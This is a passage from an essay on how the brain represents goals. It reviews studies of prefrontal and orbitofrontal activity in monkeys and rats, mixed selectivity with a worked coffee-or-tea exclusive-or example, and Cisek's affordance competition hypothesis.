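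The theory must also explain how the prefrontal cortex activates the right pattern for a situation. If a second controller chose the pattern, that controller would need explaining too. Miller and Cohen propose that when an action succeeds, a reward signal strengthens the link between the situation and the prefrontal pattern present at the time, so the situation can activate that pattern again. That could explain the road-crossing example, but not how someone can immediately obey an instruction as odd as "wink whenever I say bumblydoodle". They think it unlikely that the brain has a pattern ready for every such task, and they leave open how it makes new ones.

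### Firing that outlasts the stimulus

The theory depends on a pattern of activity that persists. In 1971, American and Japanese laboratories began recording from neurons in monkeys' prefrontal cortex that kept firing while the animals remembered something. In 1989, Shintaro Funahashi, Charles Bruce and Patricia Goldman-Rakic made the result more precise. A monkey stared at a central point while a spot flashed at one of eight places, and after a delay the monkey had to look where the spot had been. *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* recounts that a typical neuron kept firing through delays of three or six seconds, but only for one or two of the eight places.

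The usual explanation is that neurons preferring the same place excite one another, so their activity continues after the spot has gone. *Persistent Spiking Activity Underlies Working Memory* (Constantinidis, Funahashi and colleagues, 2018) presents the evidence that monkeys rely on this firing. About a quarter of the neurons in the relevant region fire selectively through the delay, and they fire less on trials where the monkey answers incorrectly. Cooling the area impairs the monkey's memory. In one experiment, the pattern of firing drifted during the delay, and the monkey's eyes later landed slightly off target in the same direction.

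This is good evidence about memory for places, but a remembered place is not the same as a goal. When a task required monkeys to look somewhere other than where the spot had been, most prefrontal neurons still represented the spot's location. Constantinidis and colleagues cite this to show that the firing is more than preparation for a movement. It also shows that most of these neurons did not represent where the monkey was aiming to look.

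Better evidence for goals comes from neurons that fire differently depending on which rule the monkey is following. In *Contextual Coding in the Prefrontal Cortex*, Park (2026) recorded from monkeys performing two memory tasks with opposing goals. Prefrontal activity represented the remembered location in the same way in both tasks, and separately represented which task the monkey was doing. In another experiment with six tasks, activity reflected the task while the monkey was still preparing. This task signal resembles Miller and Cohen's control units, and it bears on separability because it could change without altering the code for location.

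### Changing patterns and silent storage

Neurons might keep firing through a delay without the pattern of activity staying the same. Researchers can test this by training a decoder on activity from early in the delay and applying it to later activity. The decoder should keep working if the code is stable, but if the code changes, it should fail even though a decoder trained on the later activity succeeds. Constantinidis and colleagues cite studies in monkeys in which one decoder worked throughout the delay, although the firing rates of individual neurons rose and fell. In rodents, however, *Dynamically changing neuronal activity supporting working memory for predictable and unpredictable durations* reports that prefrontal neurons seldom fire throughout a delay and tend instead to fire one after another.

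A more radical proposal, called activity-silent storage, is that the brain can hold a memory for a while with no relevant firing. A burst of activity briefly strengthens the connections between neurons, and those connections keep the information until another burst revives it. Miller, Lundqvist and Bastos (2018) point out that continuous firing uses a lot of energy, and that a memory held only by firing is lost as soon as something interrupts the firing.

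The older recordings could not settle the matter, because researchers had usually averaged over many trials. If a neuron fires in one short burst per trial, at a different moment each time, its activity averaged over a hundred trials looks continuous. Lundqvist, Herman and Miller (2018), in *Working Memory*, argue that activity on single trials often does come in short, sparse bursts. Rainer (2002) had already found a hint of gaps in monkeys' prefrontal cortex, where activity fell to its baseline partway through a delay and rose again towards the end.

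Constantinidis and colleagues reply that models of sustained firing also predict irregular activity on single trials. They doubt that synaptic changes alone can maintain working memory, because one proposed type takes minutes to fade, whereas people and monkeys can replace the contents of working memory within seconds. Lundqvist answers that his group's model was never purely synaptic, since it needs spikes both to store a memory and to read it out, which leaves the two sides closer than their papers' titles suggest.

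Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, examined single trials. They recorded from an average of 329 neurons or small clusters at once while three monkeys remembered one of eight places for about a second and a half. A decoder could read the remembered place only intermittently, though it should have been able to read it throughout each trial if the population held the place continuously. Readable periods lasted 192 milliseconds on average, and the gaps between them lasted 146. During the gaps, the neurons' firing returned to its resting level and had almost no relation to the remembered place.

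To look for synaptic storage, the researchers measured which pairs of neurons tended to fire within a few thousandths of a second of each other. These pairings differed according to the remembered place, even during the gaps. But the measure depends on the timing of spikes, so it is only indirect evidence about connections. The gaps also lasted only a seventh of a second, so a mechanism that bridges them would not show that the brain can hold a memory without firing for the whole delay. Other areas might also have carried the information during the gaps. Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, found that the gaps partly coincide across distant recording sites, which makes this somewhat less likely. They still conclude that distributed firing maintains the memory, with fluctuating accuracy.

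Most plausibly, the brain holds a short-term goal partly in firing and partly in temporarily altered connections. If so, and if only what is active counts as explicit, as in Steiner's usage, the coffee drinker could stop explicitly representing her goal during a gap in the firing.

### Rats that remembered a goal without a visible code

In most of these experiments, the animal could have remembered a movement instead of a goal. For example, a rat that has to remember the left arm of a T-shaped maze can prepare to turn left. Böhm and Lee, in *Canonical goal-selective representations are absent from prefrontal cortex*, designed a task that rules this out.

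Their maze had three goal locations, three starting ports in the centre and three bridges leading outward. On each trial, lights guided the rat to one goal, where it got a small reward. It then returned to the centre, and all the bridges became impassable. The rat had to poke its nose into the ports until one produced a tone, and keep its nose there for about three seconds. A randomly chosen bridge then opened, and the rat had to find its way back to the same goal without lights for a larger reward. During the three seconds, the rat knew which goal it had to reach but not which direction it would set off in.

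Three rats learned this over roughly four to six months and chose correctly on 77 per cent of trials, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. They did about as well when the bridge was new on that trial as when they had just used it. The researchers recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, and analysed between 68 and 97 neurons per rat.

Böhm and Lee looked for the goal in every form that earlier studies had reported. They checked whether activity during the wait resembled activity at the remembered goal, and whether single neurons fired more for one goal than for another. They looked for firing sequences, for codes based on the goal's direction from the rat, and for a separate code for each combination of start and goal. They also tested whether spikes fell at particular points in the brain's slower electrical rhythms, and whether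 pairs of neurons became more or less coordinated, a proposed sign of silent storage. None of these tests revealed the goal, although the same neurons' activity clearly showed which port the rat was at.

At other times in the trial, the researchers could decode the goal from the neurons, but they could decode it about equally well from the position of the rat's head. If a rat leans towards its destination, neurons that track posture will seem to encode the goal. During the nose poke, head position didn't predict the goal. This pattern makes the negative result more convincing and raises doubts about positive results from experiments that didn't control for posture.

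The paper's reviewers worried that after so much training the rats might no longer need the prefrontal cortex. Böhm and Lee responded with recordings from two rats after the maze had been turned by 60 degrees. The rats' performance collapsed and then recovered as they relearned the task, but the recordings still showed no sign of the goal. This eases the worry, although only silencing the area would show whether the rats needed it. One reviewer also wanted the same rats tested with fixed routes, to check that the usual codes would appear in an easier task, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

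The number of trials also limits some of the conclusions. The main sessions contained 62, 64 and 110 correct trials, which is enough to detect a strong code for three goals. But that leaves only about 7 to 12 trials for each of the nine combinations of start and goal, so a weak code for these combinations could have gone undetected. The rodent medial prefrontal cortex may also do a different job from the lateral prefrontal cortex of monkeys. Still, the rats plainly remembered the goal, and the recordings did not show the activity that many theories predict in this region.

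### A destination in the orbitofrontal cortex

Basu, Gebauer and colleagues (2021), in *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals*, found a goal signal in a different part of the rat's frontal lobe. Their rats ran along a two-metre track with ten water wells, two of which gave water if the rat alternated between them. After the rat made at least six correct choices in a row, the experimenters switched to a new pair.

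While a rat was drinking, activity in the OFC indicated the well it was at. About a second before the rat set off, the activity began to indicate the next well, and it kept indicating that well throughout the run, without indicating the wells the rat passed on the way. When the rat was about to go to the wrong well, the activity at the start of the run predicted that well, so the signal tracked the rat's destination rather than the location of the water. The firing of individual neurons changed a great deal during the run, but the patterns for different destinations stayed distinct. This is some evidence that the brain can maintain a goal while the neural activity that represents it changes.

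To test whether the rats used the signal, Basu and colleagues disrupted it in three animals, using pulses of light to make OFC neurons fire. Six seconds of pulses at the start of a run caused more errors than the same pulses given when the rat began to lick at a well. Basu told Technology Networks (*The neural activity that gets us from A to B*) that one rat, which had been almost perfect until then, walked straight past the correct well. The rats mostly recovered on the next run, so they had not forgotten the task. A more demanding test would impose the pattern for one particular well and see whether the rat goes there.

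This result may be compatible with Böhm and Lee's, although it seems to contradict it. Basu and colleagues' rats had run between the same two wells several times and could leave when they liked, whereas Böhm and Lee's had to remember a new goal on every trial and wait before they knew the route. The OFC signal appeared only about a second before departure, so some other mechanism must have kept track of the next well while the rat was drinking. The OFC might represent a destination once the rat starts using it to direct a journey, rather than store it beforehand. Recording from the OFC in Böhm and Lee's maze would test this idea. If it is right, the goal signal should appear only when a bridge opens.

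### Monkeys that remembered where they had just looked

Activity that lasts for seconds may also represent the past. In *Prospective and retrospective representations of saccadic movements in primate prefrontal cortex* (2025), Calangiu, Kollmorgen and colleagues recorded from three monkeys that made eye movements to targets for a reward. Most earlier tasks had a delay before the movement and ended soon after it. In this task, the monkeys also had to keep looking at the target for about a second before the reward came, so the researchers could compare activity before and after the movement.

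The signal for the direction of the eye movement was strongest after the movement ended, and it lasted past the reward. The same kind of signal followed eye movements that the monkeys made on their own before and after a trial. Calangiu and colleagues conclude that it is a memory of the last movement, because it did not predict where the monkeys would look next and did not just reflect where their eyes were pointing. Such a memory could help the brain work out which action led to a reward.

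Activity that resembled planning was much more limited. It appeared before the delayed movements that could earn a reward. The monkeys' spontaneous glances after a reward were preceded by only a weak signal, immediately before the eyes moved. One monkey, whose electrodes were further forward, showed little planning activity even before rewarded movements. Many neurons carried both signals, often with opposite preferences, so a neuron that fired before a look to the left might fire after a look to the right.

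These recordings came from a region close to the areas that control eye movements, and a plan to move the eyes is a very small goal. Still, they give reason not to assume that any lasting prefrontal activity is a goal. They also suggest that a monkey can look where it likes without first holding a plan, at least in this region. Much of what the coffee drinker does on her way to the kitchen, such as glancing at the clock or stepping round a chair, may work the same way.

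### Knowing the instruction and not following it

People with frontal lobe damage can know a goal but fail to act on it. Miller and Cohen describe patients who struggle to name the ink colour in the Stroop task, especially when the instructions change often. In a card-sorting test where the rule changes periodically between shape, colour and number, patients with prefrontal damage usually learn the first rule but can't adapt to the next. One patient making coffee could carry out each step but did them in the wrong order, stirring the coffee before adding the cream.

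Patients might fail such tests because they have forgotten what to do, but forgetting does not explain a failure that the psychologist John Duncan and colleagues described in 1996. In their task, people read out letters from one side of a screen until a plus or minus sign indicated which side to read from next. Some patients with frontal damage ignored the sign, although they could say what it meant. Duncan and colleagues called this goal neglect.

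A patient who can state the instruction must have it stored in a form that the processes behind speech can use, but it doesn't seem to influence the processes that select which letters to read. This fits Miller and Cohen's theory, in which a goal directs behaviour only while an active pattern biases the relevant pathways. Goal neglect also shows that the test of use needs a qualification, because a state can be available for talking but not for acting. It doesn't show whether a single pattern failed to become active or many separate biases were each too weak.

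### Goals held for years

Suppose the coffee drinker has wanted a promotion for three years, though she thinks about it perhaps a few times a week. Neither sustained firing nor the synaptic changes proposed for working memory could hold the goal for that long, because the firing lasts for seconds in these experiments and the synaptic changes fade within seconds or minutes.

Miller and Cohen think that someone who decides in the morning to buy groceries after work probably doesn't keep the plan active in the prefrontal cortex all day. They suggest that the hippocampus quickly links the goal to the situation where it will matter, such as the drive home. That situation would then reactivate the prefrontal pattern, and the driver would turn towards the shop instead of home. In their railway analogy, the hippocampus lays new tracks and the prefrontal cortex switches between existing ones. They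 present this as a possibility, with most of the details still to be worked out.

A stored link between a situation and a goal is rather like a habit, since both stay inactive until something triggers them. But a habit produces a particular response, whereas a reactivated goal can influence many responses, so a driver who finds the shop closed can look for another one. The account also predicts that a driver who takes a different road home may miss the cue and make the familiar mistake of arriving without the groceries, even though she wanted them as much as ever.

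Her desire for the promotion is harder to explain because it isn't tied to one situation. She might think of it when a vacancy appears, a colleague gets a rise or her manager asks for a volunteer, and each time it would call for a different action. If separate links led from all these situations to one prefrontal pattern, that pattern would be a good candidate for an explicit goal. If each situation instead prompted its own ambitious response, her three-year desire would be distributed over the links. Experiments with delays of a few seconds can't distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would need to record the same person's brain activity over months, in situations that have little in common except the goal.

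## Can a goal be explicit when no single neuron stands for it?

If a pattern of prefrontal activity stands for the promotion, it is almost certainly spread over many neurons, most of which also respond to other things. Neuroscientists were slow to accept that cortical neurons could serve several functions. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) recall in *Mixed selectivity* that someone at a major meeting accused one of them of "turning cortex into a bowl of porridge".

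Mixed neural responses make an explicit desire hard to identify, because it isn't obvious that anything in them stands for coffee. But mixing can also make information easier for the rest of the brain to use, as a small example shows.

### One neuron and two variables

Suppose the coffee drinker likes coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon. Let D be 1 when a colleague offers her coffee and 0 when the colleague offers tea. Let T be 1 in the afternoon and 0 in the morning. A neuron's firing rate, r, could depend on these variables in three ways:

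Pure selectivity: r = a + b · D

Linear mixed selectivity: r = a + b · D + c · T

Nonlinear mixed selectivity: r = a + b · D + c · T + d · D · T

Here a is the rate for tea in the morning, b is the effect of the drink, c is the effect of the time, and d is how much the effect of the drink changes with the time. With a = 5, b = 10 and c = 4, the linear neuron fires at 5 spikes per second for tea in the morning, 15 for coffee in the morning, 9 for tea in the afternoon and 19 for coffee in the afternoon, so coffee adds 10 spikes per second at either time. If d is −10, the rate for coffee in the afternoon drops to 9, the same as for tea, and the neuron distinguishes the two drinks only in the morning.

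A neuron can mix its inputs nonlinearly just by adding them up and firing only when the sum passes a threshold. The "red" unit in the simplified Stroop network did this, responding only when it received both the red-ink input and the control signal.

Whether a neuron counts as mixed depends partly on which variables the experimenter chooses. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues point out in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (2022) that a neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward is mixed on those two variables, but might be pure if the variable is the value of an action. The same neuron can therefore be described as either a mixed cell or a value cell.

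### A preference that additive neurons cannot support

The coffee drinker accepts coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon, and refuses the other two combinations. This pattern is an exclusive-or, because she accepts a drink when exactly one of D and T is 1.

Suppose a downstream neuron has to produce her answer with a linear readout. It multiplies each input neuron's rate by a weight, adds the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold, θ. If every input neuron has pure or linear mixed selectivity, the total always has the form k + m · D + n · T, however many neurons there are and whatever their weights. To give the right answers, it must satisfy four conditions:

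Coffee, morning (yes): k + m > θ

Tea, afternoon (yes): k + n > θ

Tea, morning (no): k ≤ θ

Coffee, afternoon (no): k + m + n ≤ θ

Adding the first two inequalities gives 2k + m + n > 2θ. Adding the last two gives 2k + m + n ≤ 2θ. These results contradict each other, so no set of weights satisfies all the inequalities.

One more neuron solves the problem if it fires only for coffee in the afternoon. Its rate is D · T, and the readout can give it a weight of −2:

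| Offer | D | T | D · T | D + T − 2 · D · T | Answer with θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, morning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Coffee, morning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Tea, afternoon | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Coffee, afternoon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

If each neuron's activity is plotted on its own axis, the activity of the whole population in one situation is a point. With additive neurons, the four situations form a flat rectangle. The two "yes" corners are diagonally opposite, so no straight line can separate them from the "no" corners. The conjunctive neuron lifts one corner out of the plane, turning the rectangle into a tetrahedron. A plane can then separate any set of corners from the rest.

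The dimensionality of the representation is the number of axes needed to locate all the points. Extra neurons raise it only if their nonlinear responses differ, so a thousand copies of the coffee-in-the-afternoon neuron would add no more dimensions than one.

The limits of an additive code tighten quickly as variables are added. With two yes-or-no variables, which define four situations, a linear readout can produce 14 of the 16 possible sets of yes-or-no answers. With three variables it can produce 104 of 256, and with four only 1,882 of 65,536. A simple readout of purely additive neurons would therefore often be unable to produce wants that depend on the hour, the company, the price and the last meal.

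### Monkeys that remembered two objects

*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) made mixed selectivity famous. It analysed the activity of 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys while the monkeys remembered two objects shown one after the other. In some blocks, the monkeys then judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In others, they picked out the two objects in the right order from a set of three. The 12 possible sequences and two tasks gave 24 conditions.

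Rigotti and colleagues altered the recorded activity to remove each neuron's overall preference, for example by making its average rate the same in both tasks. With enough neurons, a decoder could still identify the task. This is possible because a neuron might fire more in the recall task than in the other task after one object, but less after another. Its average rate then carries no information about the task, but its activity does when other neurons' activity indicates which object was shown.

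The dimensionality of the original recordings was close to the maximum for 24 conditions. It fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, although a decoder could still identify the objects they had seen. The drop came from the nonlinear part of the responses. This suggests that the monkeys needed the mixtures, as well as the memory of the objects, to do the task.

Later studies differ on whether nonlinear mixing weakens when animals make errors. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports no drop in monkeys' prefrontal neurons, whose average score for nonlinear mixing was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on errors. But that score, an F ratio, averages about 1 when there is no nonlinear mixing, so these neurons may have had little nonlinear mixing to lose. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity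 neurons* found a large drop in mice that had to combine an early cue with a later one to decide which way to turn. On error trials, neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area toward the back of the brain that is important for navigation, carried 86 per cent less information about the combination of cues.

Comparing error trials with correct ones is still only a natural experiment. Distraction might make an animal lose both its mixed code and its place in the task, without the first loss causing the second. But the mice finished error trials about as quickly as correct ones, so they seemed engaged.

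Mixed neurons also change their tuning over time, which makes it even harder to say what any one of them stands for. Abbass, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Prefrontal cortex neuronal ensembles dynamically encode task features*, had monkeys steer through a virtual maze where the texture of the walls determined which coloured disc would bring a reward. In one monkey, 61 neurons responded to the texture soon after the discs appeared. One second after the discs appeared, only five still did, and more than half had become selective for something else. Yet the population in the ventral part of the prefrontal area still carried the texture, which shows that a code can persist in a population while the neurons that carry it change.

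### Separating situations and generalizing across them

A tetrahedron makes new situations harder for the coffee drinker to handle. If her brain has an unrelated pattern for every combination of drink, hour and place, a readout that learned to recognise coffee in the office may fail in a café. *The dimensionality of neural representations for control* (Badre, Bhandari and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a trade-off between separability and generalizability. High-dimensional codes keep similar situations apart so that a readout can treat each one differently, while low-dimensional codes reuse the same patterns, so what a readout learns in one situation carries over to others. Low-dimensional codes also tend to resist noise better.

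The formula for a mixed neuron explains the conflict. Changing the offer from tea to coffee changes a neuron's rate by b in the morning and by b + d in the afternoon. If d is zero for every neuron, the pattern of changes is the same at both times, so a decoder trained in the morning also works in the afternoon. Suppose instead that one neuron has b = 6 and d = −9, and another has b = −2 and d = 6. Coffee changes their rates by +6 and −2 in the morning but by −3 and +4 in the afternoon, so a decoder trained in the morning would mistake coffee for tea in the afternoon.

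Researchers test for abstraction with a method called cross-condition generalization. They train a decoder to distinguish coffee from tea in some conditions, then test it on conditions left out of training. If it succeeds, it has found a pattern that coffee produces regardless of the condition. An ordinary decoder, trained on every condition, can succeed by using a different pattern in each.

The two kinds of code are ends of a continuum. In 2020, Silvia Bernardi and colleagues reported that populations of neurons in monkeys' prefrontal cortex and hippocampus could represent several variables in a form that generalized, and that a linear decoder could still make many other distinctions from the same activity. In the formula, d would be small compared with b, but not zero. Such a code could contain one pattern for coffee and still support different answers in the morning and the afternoon.

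Dimensionality also affects whether a goal is separable from everything else. In Miller and Cohen's account, the goal sits outside the pathways from stimulus to response and biases them. Badre and colleagues contrast this with theories in which a single population of neurons mixes the goal with the stimulus, the possible responses and the expected reward, and the next stage reads the answer directly from the mixture. In an extreme version, there might be a pattern for "coffee wanted, kettle broken, colleague offering tea" but no pattern for "coffee wanted". Such tailor-made mixtures would resemble habits in leading directly from a situation to an action, and Badre and colleagues suggest that this may help a practised task become automatic.

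### What happens as a monkey learns a rule

Prefrontal codes seem to move along this continuum with experience. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues recorded from 376 neurons in two monkeys that were learning an exclusive-or rule from scratch. On each trial, the monkeys saw a colour, blue or green, and then a shape, a square or a diamond. A reward followed blue with a square and green with a diamond, but not the other two combinations. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still, but they could end a trial by looking away. As they learned the rule, they looked away more selectively on trials that would not be rewarded.

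At first, a decoder could identify the colour, the shape and the rewarded combinations, and the neurons' preferences were indistinguishable from a random mixture. By the last stage, the neurons carried less information about colour, shape and the width of the shape, which had never mattered, but as much as before about whether the combination was rewarded. The share of the variation along the population's main axis rose from about 47 to 58 per cent, another sign that the code had become simpler.

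A decoder for the rewarded combinations also generalized better late in training. However, monkeys that know the rule expect a reward on some trials and not on others, so the decoder might have detected only that expectation. To rule this out, Wójcik and colleagues introduced two new colours, pink and khaki, that had the same roles as the old ones. They then examined activity after the colour appeared but before the shape did, when the monkeys could not yet know whether a reward was coming.

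Early on, a neuron's preference between the two old colours did not predict its preference between the two new ones. By the end, these preferences were moderately correlated (r = 0.37), and a decoder trained on one pair of colours worked about as well on the other. The information had been there from the start, but its arrangement had changed so that the prefrontal cortex now had something close to a pattern for "squares are rewarded this time", whichever colour signalled it.

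This is good evidence of generality, though on a small scale. The researchers sampled new neurons in each session, so they could not track changes in individual cells. The monkeys also practised a single rule for weeks and had no reason to keep track of anything else. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that tasks in which information repeatedly becomes relevant may encourage a higher-dimensional code, which might explain why other experiments found one. Those tasks more closely resemble the situation of someone whose wants change several times a day.

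### Do frontal neurons come in types?

The description of orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) in terms of offer value, chosen value and chosen juice cells suggests that its neurons fall into distinct types. To test this, researchers measure how strongly each neuron responds to each variable and plot the neuron as a point. The points form clusters if neurons come in types, and a continuous cloud if they mix variables at random.

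Clusters would matter because a neuron can send only its own spikes down its axon. If some cells carried value and little else, other areas could receive the value just by being wired to those cells.

Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, grouped neurons in the rat orbitofrontal cortex by their responses during a task that combined perceptual judgements with choices about reward. They did not decide in advance what the groups should be, yet each group matched one variable in a simple model of choice, such as the rat's confidence in its decision. Neurons that send fibres to the striatum carried a sustained signal of integrated value. One would expect such wiring if other parts of the brain use the signal. A related study in rats, *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal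 Cortex* (2020), found single neurons that signalled confidence across different senses and supported more than one behaviour.

Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019) also found distinct types of neurons in monkeys (*Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*). They grouped the neurons once by the shape of their responses alone and once by the variable each neuron seemed to encode, then measured how well the two groupings agreed.

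But clusters don't have to correspond to single variables. *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* reports a small number of clusters in rats' lateral OFC. Neurons in every cluster carried information about the rat's choice, whether it was rewarded, and its past rewards, although just before the choice only one cluster carried information about past rewards. A researcher who stopped after finding the clusters could easily have given each one a label that described only part of what it encoded.

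Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, asked how much depends on the answer. Their group had earlier imaged the OFC of 14 mice choosing between juices and assigned each neuron to the one variable that fitted it best. In the new analysis, they let each neuron encode as many of seven variables as it needed. The method, called LASSO regression, chooses a weight β for each variable to minimise

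prediction error + λ · Σ|β|

The second term penalises every non-zero weight, so a variable is kept only if it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. Of 2,708 neurons that responded to the task, 48 per cent needed one variable, 17 per cent needed two and the rest needed three or more.

The even split may partly reflect the study's design and analysis. The seven variables were correlated with one another, so a neuron that tracked one could appear to track another. Livi and colleagues also counted a variable if it mattered in any of several time windows, so a neuron that tracked the value of a juice early in the trial and the chosen side later would count as mixed, even if it encoded only one variable at a time.

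More importantly, the circuit looked the same whether the analysis assigned each neuron one variable or several. In both cases, the values of the two juices were more prominent in layer 2/3 of the cortex, nearer the surface, and the chosen side was more prominent in the deeper layer 5. The juice values appeared in layer 2/3 about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds before layer 5 represented the values by location. The estimated directions of influence between neurons were also mostly the same. This was a reanalysis of the same recordings, so it doesn't independently confirm the circuit. But it does show that a circuit can still be described as receiving values at one stage and producing a choice at another when its neurons don't each represent a single variable.

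The most recent work may show that both sides are partly right. Livi and colleagues cite a 2025 conference poster, from a team that includes Padoa-Schioppa, which reports that most OFC neurons in monkeys are mixed, but in different ways. Neurons that combine two inputs form a continuum, whereas those that combine an input with an output fall into categories.

Mixed neurons can still carry a clean value signal as a population. In *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020) recorded from monkeys weighing costs against benefits and found separate directions in population activity for value and for choice. Activity could change along the value direction without changing along the choice direction. A direction is a set of weights, one per neuron. A pure value cell corresponds to a direction with only one nonzero weight,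 which has no special mathematical status.

### Is a readable direction an explicit representation?

Neuroscientists often call information explicit when a linear readout can extract it. A reasonable argument for this usage is that one neuron can roughly compute a weighted sum and apply a threshold in one step, so such information is immediately available to any neuron with the right connections. This seems to meet Kirsh's condition that a process can read a symbol in constant time. Steiner allowed representations to share neurons, so neurons that respond to several things are no obstacle. On this view, the coffee drinker could explicitly represent her goal even if no neuron in her brain responded to coffee alone.

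In a high-dimensional population, too much is linearly readable. There are more than 16 million ways to assign yes or no to 24 conditions, and a linear readout can produce more of them as dimensionality approaches its maximum. Most would be arbitrary categories, such as "recall trials that began with the first object, plus recognition trials that ended with the third". If linear readability were enough to make a representation explicit, a monkey's prefrontal cortex would explicitly represent a vast number of categories that are useless to monkeys.

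Requiring generalization across conditions rules out most directions that are by-products of random mixing. A direction that distinguishes coffee from tea at any hour, in any room, and whichever colleague offers the drink is unlikely to be one of them. A defender of population codes could therefore require that a goal be readable from the same direction in many situations, including new ones. This is a much better standard, and it covers much of what the test of generality was meant to capture.

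Linear readability doesn't settle whether the brain uses the direction. The experimenter chooses the variable, supplies the labels and fits the weights, and there may be no neuron with those weights. The runner's pulse would pass a test of linear readability, and might even generalize from one running track to another. Böhm and Lee's recordings suggest that an apparent goal signal may only track posture. Kimmel and colleagues start from this uncertainty, noting that it is unclear how downstream circuits read OFC activity.

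We might try to close the gap by finding the actual reader, such as a neuron in the striatum whose incoming connections match the weights. The wiring that Hirokawa and colleagues describe is a step in that direction. But even a full map of the connections would not show whether the reader's output affected what the animal did.

### Pushing activity along the direction

The more direct test is to change the activity only along the goal direction. If p is the difference between the population's average activity for coffee and for tea, the experimenter would add a small amount of p to the neurons' activity while the coffee drinker was undecided.

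It matters that the experimenter adds p rather than the decoder's weights. Suppose wanting coffee raises neuron 1's firing rate by ten spikes per second and leaves neuron 2's unchanged, while alertness raises and lowers both together. A good decoder subtracts neuron 2's rate from neuron 1's to cancel out alertness, so its weights are 1 and −1. Adding those weights to the brain's activity would suppress neuron 2, which wanting coffee never does. Any odd behaviour that followed would be hard to interpret because the pattern doesn't occur naturally.

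Exciting the same two neurons equally can serve as a control, because it adds many spikes without changing the decoder's output. If it had the same effect as stimulation that does change the output, the brain would be responding to extra activity in general and not to anything about coffee.

If pushing the woman's neural activity in the coffee direction changed her route, her answer to the colleague and her order at the café, many processes would have to be using the same state. That would be strong evidence for an explicit goal, even if no single neuron stood for it. If the push changed only her route, the direction would be part of a navigation system. If it changed nothing, the result would be hard to interpret.

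Ordinary electrodes, like those Ballesta and colleagues used, can't do this because they excite whatever neurons lie nearby. In mice, researchers can now image many neurons, pick out individual ones by their responses and activate them with light. Joshua Jennings and colleagues used this approach in the OFC in 2019. Activating neurons that had responded to feeding increased feeding, and activating neurons that had responded to other mice reduced it. This shows that particular groups of OFC neurons can influence a drive, although feeding more is a single kind of behaviour and could have several causes.

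In 2024, Amit Vinograd and colleagues came closer to pushing activity along a direction in the mouse hypothalamus, one that seems to track the intensity of an aggressive state. When they used light to activate neurons that contributed to this direction, activity moved along it, stayed there after the light went off, and moved further with each new pulse. After a push in a different direction, activity soon returned to where it had been. The direction therefore reflects a real difference in how the circuit responds. But the mice were head-fixed and watching other mice fight, so the experiment could not show whether the push made them more likely to attack.

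A full test for a goal would combine these methods with a task like the Böhm and Lee maze, in which the animal has to reach the same place by different routes. Nobody seems to have done this in monkey prefrontal cortex, where much of the evidence for abstract codes comes from. Livi and colleagues also consider targeted perturbations essential for working out what mixed neurons in the OFC contribute to a choice.

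## Are choices made in the circuits that control movement?

In 2007, the neuroscientist Paul Cisek proposed that in much animal behaviour, the brain starts to prepare several movements at once and selects one in the circuits that will guide it. This affordance competition hypothesis differs from the usual view of choice, in which the coffee drinker settles on coffee and then her brain works out how to reach for the cup. If Cisek is right, she might reach for coffee without any part of her brain having first settled on it.

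An affordance, a term from the psychologist James Gibson, is an action that the surroundings make possible at a given moment, such as grasping a cup within reach. Cisek and Kalaska (2010), in *Neural Mechanisms for Interacting with a World Full of Action Choices*, argue that brains evolved to deal with a constant stream of affordances. An animal picking fruit may have to run at any moment, so it helps to have more than one movement partly ready.

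### How a movement could win without a central decider

Suppose a colleague puts a coffee to the woman's left and a tea to her right. Her parietal and premotor cortex receive information about where the cups are. Different neurons there are most active for different directions of reach, one group for the left and another for the right. Neurons within each group excite one another and inhibit those in the other group, so a rise in one group's activity lowers the other's.

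Meanwhile, other areas send signals that favour one of the reaches. Some come from the prefrontal cortex, which receives information about what the objects are and, from the OFC, about their value. Others come from the basal ganglia, a set of deep structures that includes the striatum. Once one group is active enough, the reach begins.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a small bias can settle the matter. Each group's activity is its input minus half of the other group's activity:

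coffee reach = coffee input − 0.5 · tea reach

tea reach = tea input − 0.5 · coffee reach

If each cup supplies an input of 12, both groups settle at 8, whereas a single cup would bring its group to 12. Suppose the prefrontal cortex adds 4 to the coffee input and the basal ganglia add 2. The coffee group rises to 16 and the tea group falls to 4, so an extra input of 6 has produced a gap of 12. If a reach begins when a group's activity gets to 15, she takes the coffee. No single area compared the two drinks and sent the result to the others.

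In goods-based theories, by contrast, the brain compares the goods first and then plans a movement. The OFC neurons that respond to a juice wherever it appears fit these theories well. Christopoulos, Bonaiuto and Andersen (2015), in *A Biologically Plausible Computational Theory for Value Integration and Action Selection*, think that comparing before planning suits a decision such as whether to rent or buy a house. They think it suits a predator chasing several animals much less well, because the predator has to keep choosing as it runs: the nearest prey may escape, and every stride changes the effort needed to catch the others.

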